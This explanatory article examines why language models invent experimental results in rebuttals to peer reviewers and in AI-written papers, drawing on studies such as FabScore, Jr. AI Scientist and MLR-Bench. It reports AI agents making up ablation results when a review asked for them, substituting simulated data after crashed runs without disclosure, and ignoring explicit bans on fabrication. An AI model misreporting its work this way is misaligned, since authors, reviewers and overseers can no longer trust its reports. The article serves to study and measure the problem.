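# Invented experimental results in AI-written replies to reviewers, and the use of pauses and placeholders against them

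## Author responses to peer review and what counts as a fabricated result

An author response, or rebuttal, is a research team's written reply to the reviews of its paper, sent before a conference or journal decides whether to publish. A large language model can draft one in a minute or two. If a reviewer has asked for an experiment that the team never ran, the draft may still contain a result for it. Fabrication means reporting a number, an experiment or an outcome that no run produced, where a run is one execution of an experiment's code.

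Machine learning is a convenient field for studying the problem. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines. One of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), makes its reviews, replies and decisions public online, even for papers it rejects.

### From review to decision

Three to five reviewers usually read each ICLR paper. They list its strengths and weaknesses, ask the authors questions and give the paper a score. The authors then post their replies, and the reviewers may ask more questions and change their scores. After that, the authors take no part while the reviewers confer with the area chair, the senior researcher in charge of the paper's review.

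Authors at ICLR and ICML have about two weeks to read their reviews, run whatever experiments they still can and write a reply. The call for papers for ICLR 2027 set the release of reviews for 5 November 2026, the end of the discussion with authors for 18 November and decisions for 16 December. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, counted 125,048 reviews of 40,458 submissions by early November, about three for each paper. ICML 2026 gave authors from 24 March to 7 April and limited each message to 5,000 characters. Its review form requires reviewers to state at the end whether the rebuttal addressed their main concerns.

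Conferences differ on whether a reply may include new results. The ICLR author guidelines let authors upload a revised paper during the discussion and add a tenth page for new results. NeurIPS (2026) also allows new results, in up to 10,000 characters per review, but does not accept revised papers or uploaded files. It also forbids links, except that authors may send the area chair anonymized code if a reviewer has asked for it. By contrast, the robotics conference CoRL told reviewers in 2025 not to request additional experiments, and authors that they could ignore any such request without harm to their paper.

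Where new results are welcome, acceptance can seem to depend on them. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found that ICLR 2025 accepted 55.7% of the papers whose average rating rose after the rebuttal and 7.8% of those whose rating did not change. That comparison overstates the rebuttal's effect because the second group includes many papers whose authors had given up. Authors answered 96% of the reviews whose scores later rose, but only 66% of those whose scores did not change. Arbuzov and colleagues made a narrower comparison, among papers that remained under consideration and had one review well below the others. ICLR accepted 53% of them when that low score rose and 19% when it did not. The records do not show whether the higher score influenced the decision or followed it, and authors under a deadline are unlikely to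 consider the difference.

### Baselines, ablations and empirical critiques

Missing baselines and ablations come up often. A baseline is an existing method that the authors run under the same conditions as their own, so that readers can see whether the new method improves on it. Without this comparison, a high score may only mean that the test was easy. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method and measures the result again, to find out whether that part contributes anything. If no ablation was run, the improvement may come from some other component or from longer training.

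Reviewers ask for such things because it is their job. ICML instructs them to check whether the experiments test the paper's hypotheses and whether its claims follow from the results, and to ask key questions only where an answer would probably change their evaluation. Kargaran and colleagues used a language model to sort the weaknesses named in reviews of 4,000 ICLR papers. The most common complaints about experiments were weak or insufficient baselines, too few datasets, missing ablations and poor reproducibility.

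An empirical critique is an objection that authors can meet only with data. If the data do not exist, an honest reply can report a new experiment, promise one, or explain why the paper stands without it.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, including every number in it. A paper proposes a new method of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. The paper reports an accuracy of 84.1%, the average of five runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The reviewers make three comments:

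(a) Why does the method use an L1 loss (training to reduce error measured as the sum of absolute differences)? The reason is in the main text.

(b) How much do the results vary between runs? The appendix lists all five, from 83.2% to 84.9%.

(c) How does the method compare with LoRA, a widely used technique that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters? The authors never tested LoRA.

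A careful reader of the paper could answer the first two comments without speaking to the authors. Comment (c) is an empirical critique, and neither the paper nor the reviews contain the answer.

### Three ways of using an assistant

In direct-to-text generation, the model receives the paper and the reviews and writes the whole reply in one step, with no separate planning or checking. The model may be a general chatbot or one trained on past papers and their rebuttals. Ruan and Gurevych (2026), in *Author-in-the-Loop Response Generation and Evaluation*, point out that some earlier systems worked from the reviewers' comments alone, although many concerns call for information that only the authors have, such as results from new experiments.

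The second way is a long chat in which the author pastes in one concern after another, objects to the drafts and asks for changes. The author has many chances to mention that nobody has tested LoRA, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to bring it up. In *Paper2Rebuttal*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) also object that the chat window hides how the model divided up the reviews and which passages it relied on, so the quality of the reply depends heavily on the author's skill at prompting.

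A staged system splits the reviews into separate concerns, looks for evidence on each, and draws up a plan that the author can inspect before it drafts the reply. RebuttalAgent, which Ma and colleagues built, works this way. For a comment like (c), its plan lists work for the author to do, not a result.

Criticism of direct-to-text generation comes largely from people who build staged systems, and they have an interest in finding fault with the alternative. Ma and colleagues say it tends to fabricate experimental results and to over-commit, promising work that the author has not agreed to or cannot deliver. In *Defend*, Khatri and Patwardhan (2026) compared their author-guided tool with direct generation and with two methods that work through a review piece by piece, one of them in a sequence of reasoning steps without the author. In their experiments and user study, direct generation did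 poorly on factual correctness and on refuting the specific point at issue.

For comment (c), however, the number of stages matters less than whether one of them consults the author. Adding stages gives a system no more information about LoRA's accuracy if none of them has access to the author or the experiment files.

### Five faults in a reply

A reply to comment (c) can be bad in several ways, which require different checks. The sample sentences below are invented, like the rest of the example.

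If an author response includes the sentence "Under the same settings, LoRA reaches 81.7%" but no one trained LoRA, the result is fabricated. A reviewer takes a reported accuracy as a record of something measured, so the sentence was a fabrication when the authors posted it, even if a real run later gives 81.7% or something close to it.

A reply to reviewers may describe an experiment that was never run: "Following the reviewer's suggestion, we trained LoRA on the same data with three random seeds." The design is sensible and no result is given, but the sentence is false because the training never happened. Changing "we trained" to "we could train" would make it an honest proposal.

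*An outcome claimed without a number*, such as "Our method outperforms LoRA," is also a fabrication if no run compared the two methods. It is the easiest of the five to let through, partly because it sounds like the confident claims common in academic prose and partly because a check that looks only for suspicious figures will miss it.

Misattribution is the reporting of a real number for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Suppose a reply to comment (c) says, "LoRA reaches 83.2%, so our method is ahead by 0.9 points," when no LoRA experiment took place and 83.2% is the weakest of the authors' own five runs. The sentence would pass a test of internal consistency, since 84.1 minus 83.2 is 0.9, and a search of the authors' files would find the value 83.2. A reply to comment (b) could misattribute a number without implying an experiment that never took place, by giving the best run, 84.9%,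 as the average of all five. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) separates misattribution from the invention of numbers because the two need different remedies, and reports that misattribution was the more common fault in a sample of papers written by AI research agents.

An AI-written rebuttal may say "We will add a full comparison with LoRA to the final version" when the author has not agreed to do so. This sentence reports no result, so it is not a fabrication in the sense defined above. Such promises are normal in rebuttals, so an unauthorized one attracts no notice. *Commitment Checklist* (Chen and Gurevych, 2026) defines an author commitment as an explicit statement that the authors will add, revise, clarify or provide something beyond the original submission. It estimated that papers at ICLR 2025 averaged 11.8 commitments each, and that about 24% of these never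 appeared in the final version. Missing experiments and comparisons were the largest group of broken promises, at 28%. Language models did both the counting and the checking, and agreed with human reference answers only about three times in four, so the figures are approximate. They cover promises that authors posted under their own names, and do not measure how many an assistant had made up.

One sentence can combine several of these faults. "We trained LoRA with three seeds and it reached 81.7%, which confirms the advantage of our method" describes an experiment that nobody ran, gives an invented result and draws a conclusion from that result.

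### What a reader of the reply can detect

A reviewer who has only the reply cannot establish any of the five. At most, the reviewer can see that support is missing.

| Fault, in reply to comment (c) | What the reply alone shows | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Invented number | Nothing amiss | Whether a LoRA run exists in the authors' records |
| Experiment described but never run | That no result follows | The same records |
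| Outcome claimed without a number | That the claim has no figures behind it | Results for both methods under the same conditions |
| Real number attached to the wrong run | Nothing amiss | The run and file from which the number came |
| Promise the author never made | That someone has made a promise | Asking the author |

"Outperforms LoRA" is therefore the only false result that a reviewer can challenge just from reading the reply, by asking for the numbers. Asking may make matters worse if the author passes the request back to the same assistant, which could then invent the numbers too.

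The original paper is of limited help in spotting an invented result. It contains no LoRA experiment, but a reply that reports new results should include things the paper lacks. An alert reviewer might recognize 83.2% from the appendix, though two methods can easily score the same. At NeurIPS, the reviewer has no revised paper or uploaded logs to consult. ICLR accepts a revised paper, but its tables can also contain invented numbers. Authors there may also share code, which the ICLR guidelines encourage but do not require reviewers to examine.

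The author is much better placed to catch these errors. An author who knows that the team never trained LoRA can immediately strike out the invented number, the imaginary experiment and the unsupported claim, and also knows which promises the team has agreed to. The misattributed figure is harder to catch when it looks familiar, especially for a co-author who did not run the experiments.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* likewise treats a substantial falsehood produced by a language model as the authors' own violation of the conference's code of ethics, which may lead to rejection of the paper without further review. The policy refers to the submission, but the code also covers the discussion of papers. An ICLR blog post on language models quotes the code's ban on conduct that would "fabricate or falsify data, or misrepresent results."

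## Why a language model invents results when a reviewer asks for an experiment

Suppose a researcher pastes comment (c) on the invented paper into an assistant and asks for a reply. An honest draft would say that the team has not run the comparison with LoRA. A model can write that sentence as easily as any other, but several things make an invented result more likely. Mathematical proof supports part of this explanation, while other parts rest on a few examples.

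### Learning from replies that report new experiments

Where the rules allow new results, human authors can answer a request for an experiment by running it. Their reply then contains figures from their own results that appear in neither the submitted paper nor the reviews. A model that learns from the exchange is trained to reproduce the reply from the paper and the reviews, without access to those results.

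Suppose the training data includes a reply from another team, whose paper reports 79.5% for its method. A reviewer asked about LoRA, and the team ran it and wrote, "LoRA reaches 77.9%." Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make each word of this reply more probable, given the paper, the review and the words before it. The model can learn the phrase "LoRA reaches" because many replies contain similar phrases. It can't work out 77.9 from the input, but training still penalizes it for giving that figure a low probability. Over thousands of examples, the model does best by learning what such figures usually look like. They might be percentages with one decimal place, a little below the score of the team's own method.

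In symbols, let x stand for the paper and reviews, z for whatever the authors found after submission, and y for their reply. The authors write y from both x and z. The model has only x, and its average training loss, −log p(y | x), is lowest when its output follows

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over z.

The sum covers everything authors in this position might have found, including nothing, and weights each possibility by its probability. A model that fits the distribution perfectly will therefore write as if one of those possibilities were true.

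Suppose this model is given comment (c), and that 70 of every 100 training replies to such requests reported a number, while the other 30 promised the experiment or declined to run it. A well-fitted model will report a number about seven times in ten, whether or not anyone has run the experiment. Once the draft reads "Under the same settings, LoRA reaches", nearly every likely continuation is a number, and 81.7% looks reasonable beside 84.1%. More training on the same data would not help, because a model that fit the data perfectly would still report a number seven times in ten.

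Ma and colleagues make this argument briefly. They think fine-tuning on papers and responses makes a model memorize experimental outcomes that do not transfer to other papers, instead of learning the logic of a good response. They offer this as a reason for their design, not as an experimental finding.

He, Lyu and Fung (2026), in *Dancing in Chains*, come closer to a test. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, directly on human rebuttals and had an automated grader score its replies to 6,000 reviewer comments. The average score fell from 7.96 to 6.35 out of 10 after fine-tuning. But the grader scored clarity, persuasiveness, constructiveness and tone, so the drop does not measure how many experiments either version invented. Measuring the effect of the missing results would require training two models on the same replies, giving only one of them the authors' results as input, and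 counting the unsupported numbers that each produces.

### Facts that no pattern can supply

An assistant can invent results even if it never trained on rebuttals. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of text, leads to hallucinations, which the paper defines as plausible falsehoods. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

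The proof turns writing into a yes-or-no problem. Take a mixture of valid statements and errors, half of each, and count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Any language model can serve as a classifier in this way. Its rate of errors when writing is then at least

2 × (its misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is also small, because there are 364 wrong dates. If the training text contains nothing that separates right dates from wrong ones, the misclassification rate is high and the model must often write wrong dates. One consequence concerns facts that the training text mentions exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts are of this kind, a model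 fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model may guess an obscure birthday correctly because the birthday exists. Comment (c) asks for LoRA's accuracy on the authors' data, but no such result exists, so any number in the reply is an error and only replies that report none are valid. The model can still estimate what LoRA would probably score, which makes an invented figure harder to spot.

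*Innovation* (2026) also points out that an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, has no separate notion of truth and treats any statement as a fact if it belongs to the distribution from which the training documents come. By that standard, "LoRA reaches 81.7%" could be a fact because some other team once wrote it, even though only the present team's own runs count in an author response.

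None of this makes invention inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise returns "I don't know." It never hallucinates, though it would be a poor general model of language. Developers also train models further after pretraining, often to reduce falsehoods, which leaves the question of why models still invent results after that training.

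### Credit for guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

A penalty for errors changes when guessing is worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds k/(1 + k). Kalai and colleagues propose that test designers choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). A guess then has a positive average score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. The table applies the formula to a weak guess and a fairly good one.

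| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence at which guessing starts to pay | Expected score with a 20% chance of being right | Expected score with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −2.2 | +0.2 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −7.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers on a scale of 1 to 10. Even its rubric suggests that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues add that language models used as graders sometimes mark an incorrect bluff as correct.

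The arithmetic is sound, but the link between benchmark scores and a model's behavior is less certain. It assumes that developers train and select models to do well on these tests, which is plausible, and that a habit learned there carries over to other work. *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research by OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but mostly encourage guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research published in *Nature*, likewise describes accuracy-based tests as rewarding unwarranted guesses.

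Comment (c) doesn't quite fit the argument, because an exam question has a correct answer. An invented LoRA result has no chance of being right, so a grader with access to the team's records would give it no points even without a penalty. But graders of draft rebuttals usually have only the text. Suppose a grader gives one point for an invented result it misses, deducts k points for one it detects, and gives zero for an honest admission. If q is the chance of detection, an invented result earns (1 − q) − kq points on average, which is positive when q is below 1/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3, inventing a result scores better on average than an honest admission until the grader detects one invented result in four. Giving the honest admission half a point would lower that threshold to one in eight. If the grader cannot check whether a run took place, q may be close to zero, and even a severe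 penalty will have little effect.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that measures guessing directly. The model gets 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, without documents or tools. It is told to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined.

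Late-2026 models differ widely on this measure. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting.

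These percentages are easy to misread because the denominator leaves out correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so a rate of 11% on the other 42% means about five wrong answers per hundred questions. The published rate and overall score for Claude Opus 5.5 imply that it gave more correct answers than Carbon, about 65 per hundred, but also more wrong ones, about 17.

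A model's rate can change quickly from one release to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. It then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a newer assistant is not necessarily more willing to leave a question unanswered.

The 59% rate can't be applied directly to invented LoRA results, because the test differs from a rebuttal. The test requires the model to recall established facts from memory, whereas a rebuttal assistant has the paper in front of it and could notice that the comparison is missing. But the test instructions also explicitly encourage the model to abstain, which a reviewer's comment does not. Still, some leading models often answer wrongly even when told to prefer silence, while others rarely do, so advanced models do not inevitably guess this often.

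### A reward for persuasion

General tests at least reward correct answers, but a model trained specifically to write rebuttals may be rewarded for something else. With RebuttalAgent, He and colleagues tried to make a model persuasive by having it infer the reviewer's attitude and concerns, choose a strategy and then write the reply. This system is unrelated to Ma and colleagues' staged system of the same name.

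Before training the model, they removed comments that required new experiments, such as a comparison with another baseline, to prevent it from inventing data. They would have removed a comment like (c).

That precaution was incomplete. Larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, wrote the smaller model's training replies with the original authors' rebuttal as a source. The smaller model received only the review, the comment and relevant passages from the paper. If the authors had mentioned a new experiment while answering another kind of question, it could appear in the training reply with no support in the smaller model's input. Training on human rebuttals creates the same mismatch.

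Reinforcement learning came next. The model wrote five candidate replies to each comment, and an earlier version of the same model did most of the scoring. Training then made the higher-scoring replies more likely. The total reward was a weighted sum:

R = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × response quality + 0.3 × diversity.

The format score depends only on whether the required sections are present. For the reasoning score, the grader compares the model's analysis and strategy with reference versions and is told to "penalize hallucinations," but that instruction doesn't cover the reply that the reviewer would read.

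Two scores, which together carry 60% of the weight, apply to the reply itself. The response-quality score covers tone, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness, which He and colleagues define as commitment to revisions and "specific actions taken." They also list correct use of evidence among the criteria, so a grader might mark down a claim that contradicts the passages from the manuscript, but it has no records with which to check a claim about a new experiment. The diversity score discourages stock phrases, and its instructions exclude technical correctness from the assessment. Their examples of good style include a sentence announcing that the authors have now corrected a number throughout the manuscript.

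This reward has no specific penalty for inventing an experiment in the reply. An invented experiment could even raise the score, because it looks like both evidence and an action taken.

Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the 6,000 comments from 8.27, after the initial fine-tuning, to 9.42. Training without the response-quality score gave an average of 8.63, a larger drop than removing either the format check or the score for analysis. Three experienced reviewers rated replies to 100 comments without knowing which system had written them, and gave the trained model 9.57 against 8.50 for the original Qwen3-8B. They judged the same four qualities as the automated grader, none of which is factual accuracy, so the scores cannot show whether persuasive training increased fabrication. Counting invented experiments before and after reinforcement learning would test that directly.

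In one published example, a reviewer asked how a paper defined its "canonical space," a fixed reference space for describing a changing shape, and whether the choice affected performance. The trained model replied that "additional experiments" with different sampling strategies and starting conditions had shown robust performance, with slightly faster convergence under one strategy. A model that receives a review and some passages of text cannot run experiments, and He and colleagues give no source for these. They present the reply as an improvement on the original model's, and their commentary repeats the claim that additional ablation studies had taken place.

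The paper includes another pair of replies to show the benefit of the diversity score. The reviewer had asked whether an algorithm would have to start over if the user introduced new evidence. The model trained without the diversity score answered yes, and the model trained with it answered no. The replies contradict each other about how the authors' own algorithm works, but the paper compares them only for repetition and variety.

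### What the request takes for granted

The wording of a request can also lead a model to invent an answer. "What accuracy did LoRA reach?" falsely presupposes that someone ran LoRA. Comment (c), "How does the method compare with LoRA?", is milder because the reply could be "We don't know." Then the author adds, "Write our reply to this reviewer," and the assistant has to speak for a team whose unpublished work it has not seen. Rebuttals often answer such questions with a small table, and once a draft has a row labelled "LoRA", it has a space for the number.

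The exchange about the canonical space offers some support. The original Qwen3-8B, without the persuasive training, also answered the question about performance. It said the choice had a significant effect, while the trained model described performance as "robust to reasonable choices." Neither reply mentioned that the authors might not have tested it. Persuasive training cannot explain why the original model answered so readily, but the wording of the question might. However, one comment with two replies is only an illustration, and the passages from the paper may have supported part of one answer.

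Sycophancy, a model's tendency to favor what its user wants to hear over what is accurate, could also lead it to invent results. In a rebuttal, the author wants the paper accepted and the reviewer wants the experiment, so a favorable LoRA result would satisfy both. He and colleagues' instructions add to this pressure by stating that the reply's ultimate goal is to strengthen the paper's position for acceptance. They include no procedure for a comment that the supplied passages cannot answer.

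A language model can invent an answer even when it is allowed to abstain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to give the day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it produced three different dates, all wrong. The request allowed the model not to answer but also specified the format of an answer, and the test cannot separate the effects of the two.

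A controlled experiment on comment (c) could measure how much the wording, the table and the pressure to please each affect the number of invented results. It would use the same model and paper and change only the request. One version would use the reviewer's original wording, another would add "If no comparison exists, say so," and a third would supply a table with an empty LoRA row. Further versions could remove the author's stated hope of acceptance. The examples from *Dancing in Chains* cannot separate these effects because they change the model's training instead of the request.

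### Ignorance, guessing and knowing misreport

A model can produce the same false sentence, "LoRA reaches 81.7%," through ignorance, a guess, or a knowing misreport. In ignorance, nothing in the model's processing marks the result as missing or doubtful. In a guess, the model has some usable signal of uncertainty but produces a specific number anyway. In a knowing misreport, the model has registered that no run took place and can use that information, but still reports one. A reader of the finished reply cannot tell which of these happened, but they call for different remedies. Better information should help with ignorance but not with a knowing misreport, because the model already has the information it needs.

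If 20 drafts of the reply to comment (c) give 20 different accuracies for LoRA, the model is probably not recalling a stored fact. The three wrong birthdays show this pattern. Kalai and colleagues also cite methods that detect hallucinations by looking for inconsistent answers to related questions. Agreement between drafts would prove little, though, because a model could produce the same plausible figure every time.

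Asking the model separately whether the paper contains a LoRA experiment tests whether it can extract that information from its input. If it correctly answers no and then writes that LoRA reaches 81.7%, it did not lack the relevant information about the paper. It might still have assumed that the author had run the experiment since submission. Adding the sentence "The authors have not run LoRA and have no results for it" to the original request supplies the missing information. If the model still invents a result, it may have failed to use that sentence when writing the reply, but the information was available to it.

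Varying the stated penalty for unsupported numbers helps to identify guessing. The request could set a penalty of nine points for an unsupported number and none for an admission of ignorance. If inventions become rarer as the penalty rises, the model must have had some signal of which claims were doubtful. If their frequency doesn't change, the model may lack that signal or may not be applying the scoring rule.

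Researchers can also examine the model's internal activations. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that these activations, as well as the model's answers to direct questions about its confidence, carry information about whether its statements are correct. Researchers could train a detector on cases where they know whether a run exists, then apply it as the model writes the LoRA figure. A strong signal that the run is missing would count against simple ignorance. To show that the model knowingly misreported the result, researchers would also need to show that the signal affects what the model writes, for example by altering the signal and checking whether the invented result disappears. Written reasoning that notes there was no run and then proposes a believable number would be stronger evidence still, but reasoning without such a remark would not rule out a knowing misreport.

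The canonical-space reply is a single draft, so it can't settle any of this. Oddly, the model left a placeholder for the section number, referring the reviewer to "Section X.Y" of the revised paper, but filled in findings from experiments for which there is no source.

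## How often AI-written research reports results that were never obtained

Most measurements of invented results are of AI research agents, which are language models that can also write code, run experiments and turn the outcome into a complete paper. These agents write papers rather than rebuttals, but one of them revised its drafts in response to reviews, so it was in much the same position as an assistant facing comment (c).

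### When a reviewer asked for ablations

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system modeled on a new research student. It takes one published paper and its code, proposes an improvement, edits the code until the results beat the original, runs ablations and writes a paper. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did the coding and the writing. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a NeurIPS-style review of the draft, and the writing agent revised the draft.

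When a review listed too few ablations as a weakness, the writing agent often made up ablation results, and the review score then rose. The reviewing model had access only to the manuscript, and a human author would have had to check the result files to find the made-up results.

Miyai and colleagues tried two remedies. They told the agent "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS" if a review asked for an experiment or comparison that the available information could not support. They also gave it a structured summary of the experiments that had actually been run, detailing each setting and its outcome. The summary mattered more, since the agent still tended to invent results despite the ban unless it had enough correct information about the real experiments.

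This is probably because the system had already run its own ablations, so a good summary gave the agent real results to report. For comment (c), nobody ran LoRA, and the agent could truthfully report only that. A complete list of experiments would show that LoRA was missing, but the agent would still have to notice this and say so.

The system's papers also drew comments like (c). The team submitted some papers written by an earlier version to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems were the main authors and the reviewers. The reviewers objected that the papers compared each new method only with the one it extended. Miyai and colleagues accepted the criticism and said that such systems still could not choose other methods and reproduce them accurately, so a person would have to do it.

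Some invented results remained despite both remedies. The researchers checked three finished papers against the code and results and found that at least two described additional experiments that were never run, although the agent had been explicitly told to leave such things out. The inventions were in the ablations and further analysis rather than the main results, so even a human reviewer could easily miss them.

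A high review score did not mean that a paper was free of invented results. DeepReviewer, a model trained to assess papers, gave the system's 18 papers an average of 5.30 out of 10. In one group of six, the researchers chose a paper that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.50, and found more hallucinated numbers and claims in the higher-scoring ones. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also reports that AI reviewers often accept fabricated papers.

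The Jr. AI Scientist report is good evidence that a reviewer's request can prompt an invented experiment, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It doesn't give the number of drafts with invented ablations or measure how much each remedy reduced that number.

### Errors in the writing alone

*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) later tested the writing of papers separately from the research behind them. For each of 51 published papers, the researchers gave an agent a short summary, the real tables, figures and references, and the code if available. The agent had to write the paper from these materials. GPT-5.4 then picked out claims that contradicted the original, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rechecked them.

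Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged more than ten hallucinations per paper, and OpenAI's Codex about three, but Claude Code's papers scored higher for presentation. The models ranged from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the newer ones performed better.

A rebuttal assistant works under similar conditions, since it has the paper's real tables but usually can't run experiments. But the count includes wrong numbers and faulty descriptions of methods as well as invented results, and it leaves out plausible additions that don't contradict the original paper. For example, an invented comparison with LoRA might not be counted if the original paper contained nothing about LoRA.

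### Checking reported numbers against the code

*FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts individual claims instead of whole papers. A coding agent lists every numerical result in a paper's tables and results section, along with each figure, and compares each claim with the code, data and logs that came with the paper. If that is inconclusive, the agent runs the code and compares the output with the claim.

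They applied the tool to 144 AI-written papers containing 6,978 claims. It verified 50.0% of the claims, could not settle 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated.

FabScore's definition of fabrication is much wider than the reporting of a result that no run produced. It covers any conflict between the paper and its code or data, and any conflict between a reported result and the one the code gives. An honest programming mistake can therefore count as fabrication. The tool sorts fabrications into three types:

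- Data fabrication (1.4% of claims) means that the code used different data from the data described, for example synthetic data in place of a real dataset.
- Experiment fabrication (16.8%) means that the code did not carry out the procedure described.
- Result fabrication (3.0%) means that the code matched the description but the reported number was wrong. One paper reported a change of about 10 percentage points where its own results file recorded 2.2.

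The 3.0% is small partly because of how FabScore assigns labels. A claim with several faults gets only one label, with data faults taking priority, then experiment faults, then result faults. Many made-up numbers also come from the code itself. In one Agents4Science submission, the evaluation script started from a fixed success rate of 0.85 and added random noise, and the paper reported a success rate of 85.5%. Because the program did print numbers like that, FabScore classed the claim as experiment fabrication. Simulated or fixed values accounted for 44.6% of experiment fabrications, or about 7.5% of all claims.

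FabScore counts a claim as fabricated only if visible evidence contradicts the paper. It classifies a claim without any relevant code or records as unverifiable. If the invented paper reported 81.7% for LoRA and its files contained no trace of a LoRA experiment, that number would be among the unverifiable 28.8%. Neither the 3.0% nor the 21.2% is therefore an estimate of how often an AI system invents a result for an experiment that nobody attempted.

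The rates also differ greatly between sources. The AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS are automated research systems, while the Agents4Science papers are conference submissions with some human involvement.

| Source | Year and models | Claims | Fabricated | Unverifiable | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 2024; GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek Coder | 1,271 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
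| MLR-Agent | 2025; o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 530 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2025; models not listed | 2,438 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 2025; models not listed | 1,387 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 2026; models not listed | 1,352 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS did well because it is the newest system, probably uses better models, and divides the work among several agents. The AI Scientist edits code that people supplied and uses fixed datasets, so it has fewer opportunities to go wrong. MLR-Agent has a simpler design and starts without such code. These explanations are plausible, but the systems differ in age, models and design at once, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. The FARS figure amounts to about five claims in three papers.

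The 11.7% fabrication rate for accepted Agents4Science papers is misleadingly low, because the tool reached no verdict on more than two-thirds of their claims. Among the claims it did settle, about 37% were fabricated by its definition, compared with 64% in the rejected papers.

Six people with AI research experience checked the fabrications the tool reported in 30 papers. With Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the coding agent, they confirmed 142 of 144. They did not look for fabrications the tool had missed, but a second trial suggests that it missed many. With Codex running GPT-5.4, the tool reported 337 fabrications in the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270. The researchers chose Claude Code for the full study because it produced fewer false positives, so the published 21.2% is probably too low even by FabScore's own definition, unless the two agents divided the papers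 into claims very differently.

AI reviewers noticed few of these problems. In the 38 Agents4Science papers with fabrications, FabScore found 1,027 false claims, and the conference's AI reviews had raised concerns about 142 of them (14%). Of the reviews that caught something, most pointed to a contradiction within the paper, and only 4.1% pointed to a mismatch with the code. A rebuttal is much shorter than a paper, so it gives a reviewer fewer chances to find a contradiction.

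### Invention after a failed run

An assistant that can run experiments may still invent results when a run fails. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten machine-learning research tasks. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the intended experiment. The often-quoted figure of 80% comes from these ten tasks.

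Ten tasks are too few for a precise rate. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, but the researchers picked them for their suitability. FabScore, which used a different checking method and a wider mix of models, later found fabrications in 15 of 30 papers from MLR-Agent, the system built for this benchmark.

The execution logs in *MLR-Bench* show that problems often began when a program crashed or needed software that the agent could not install. The agent then generated simulated results and carried on without reporting the failure. It did this even when explicitly told not to fabricate, much as the writing agent in Jr. AI Scientist ignored a similar ban.

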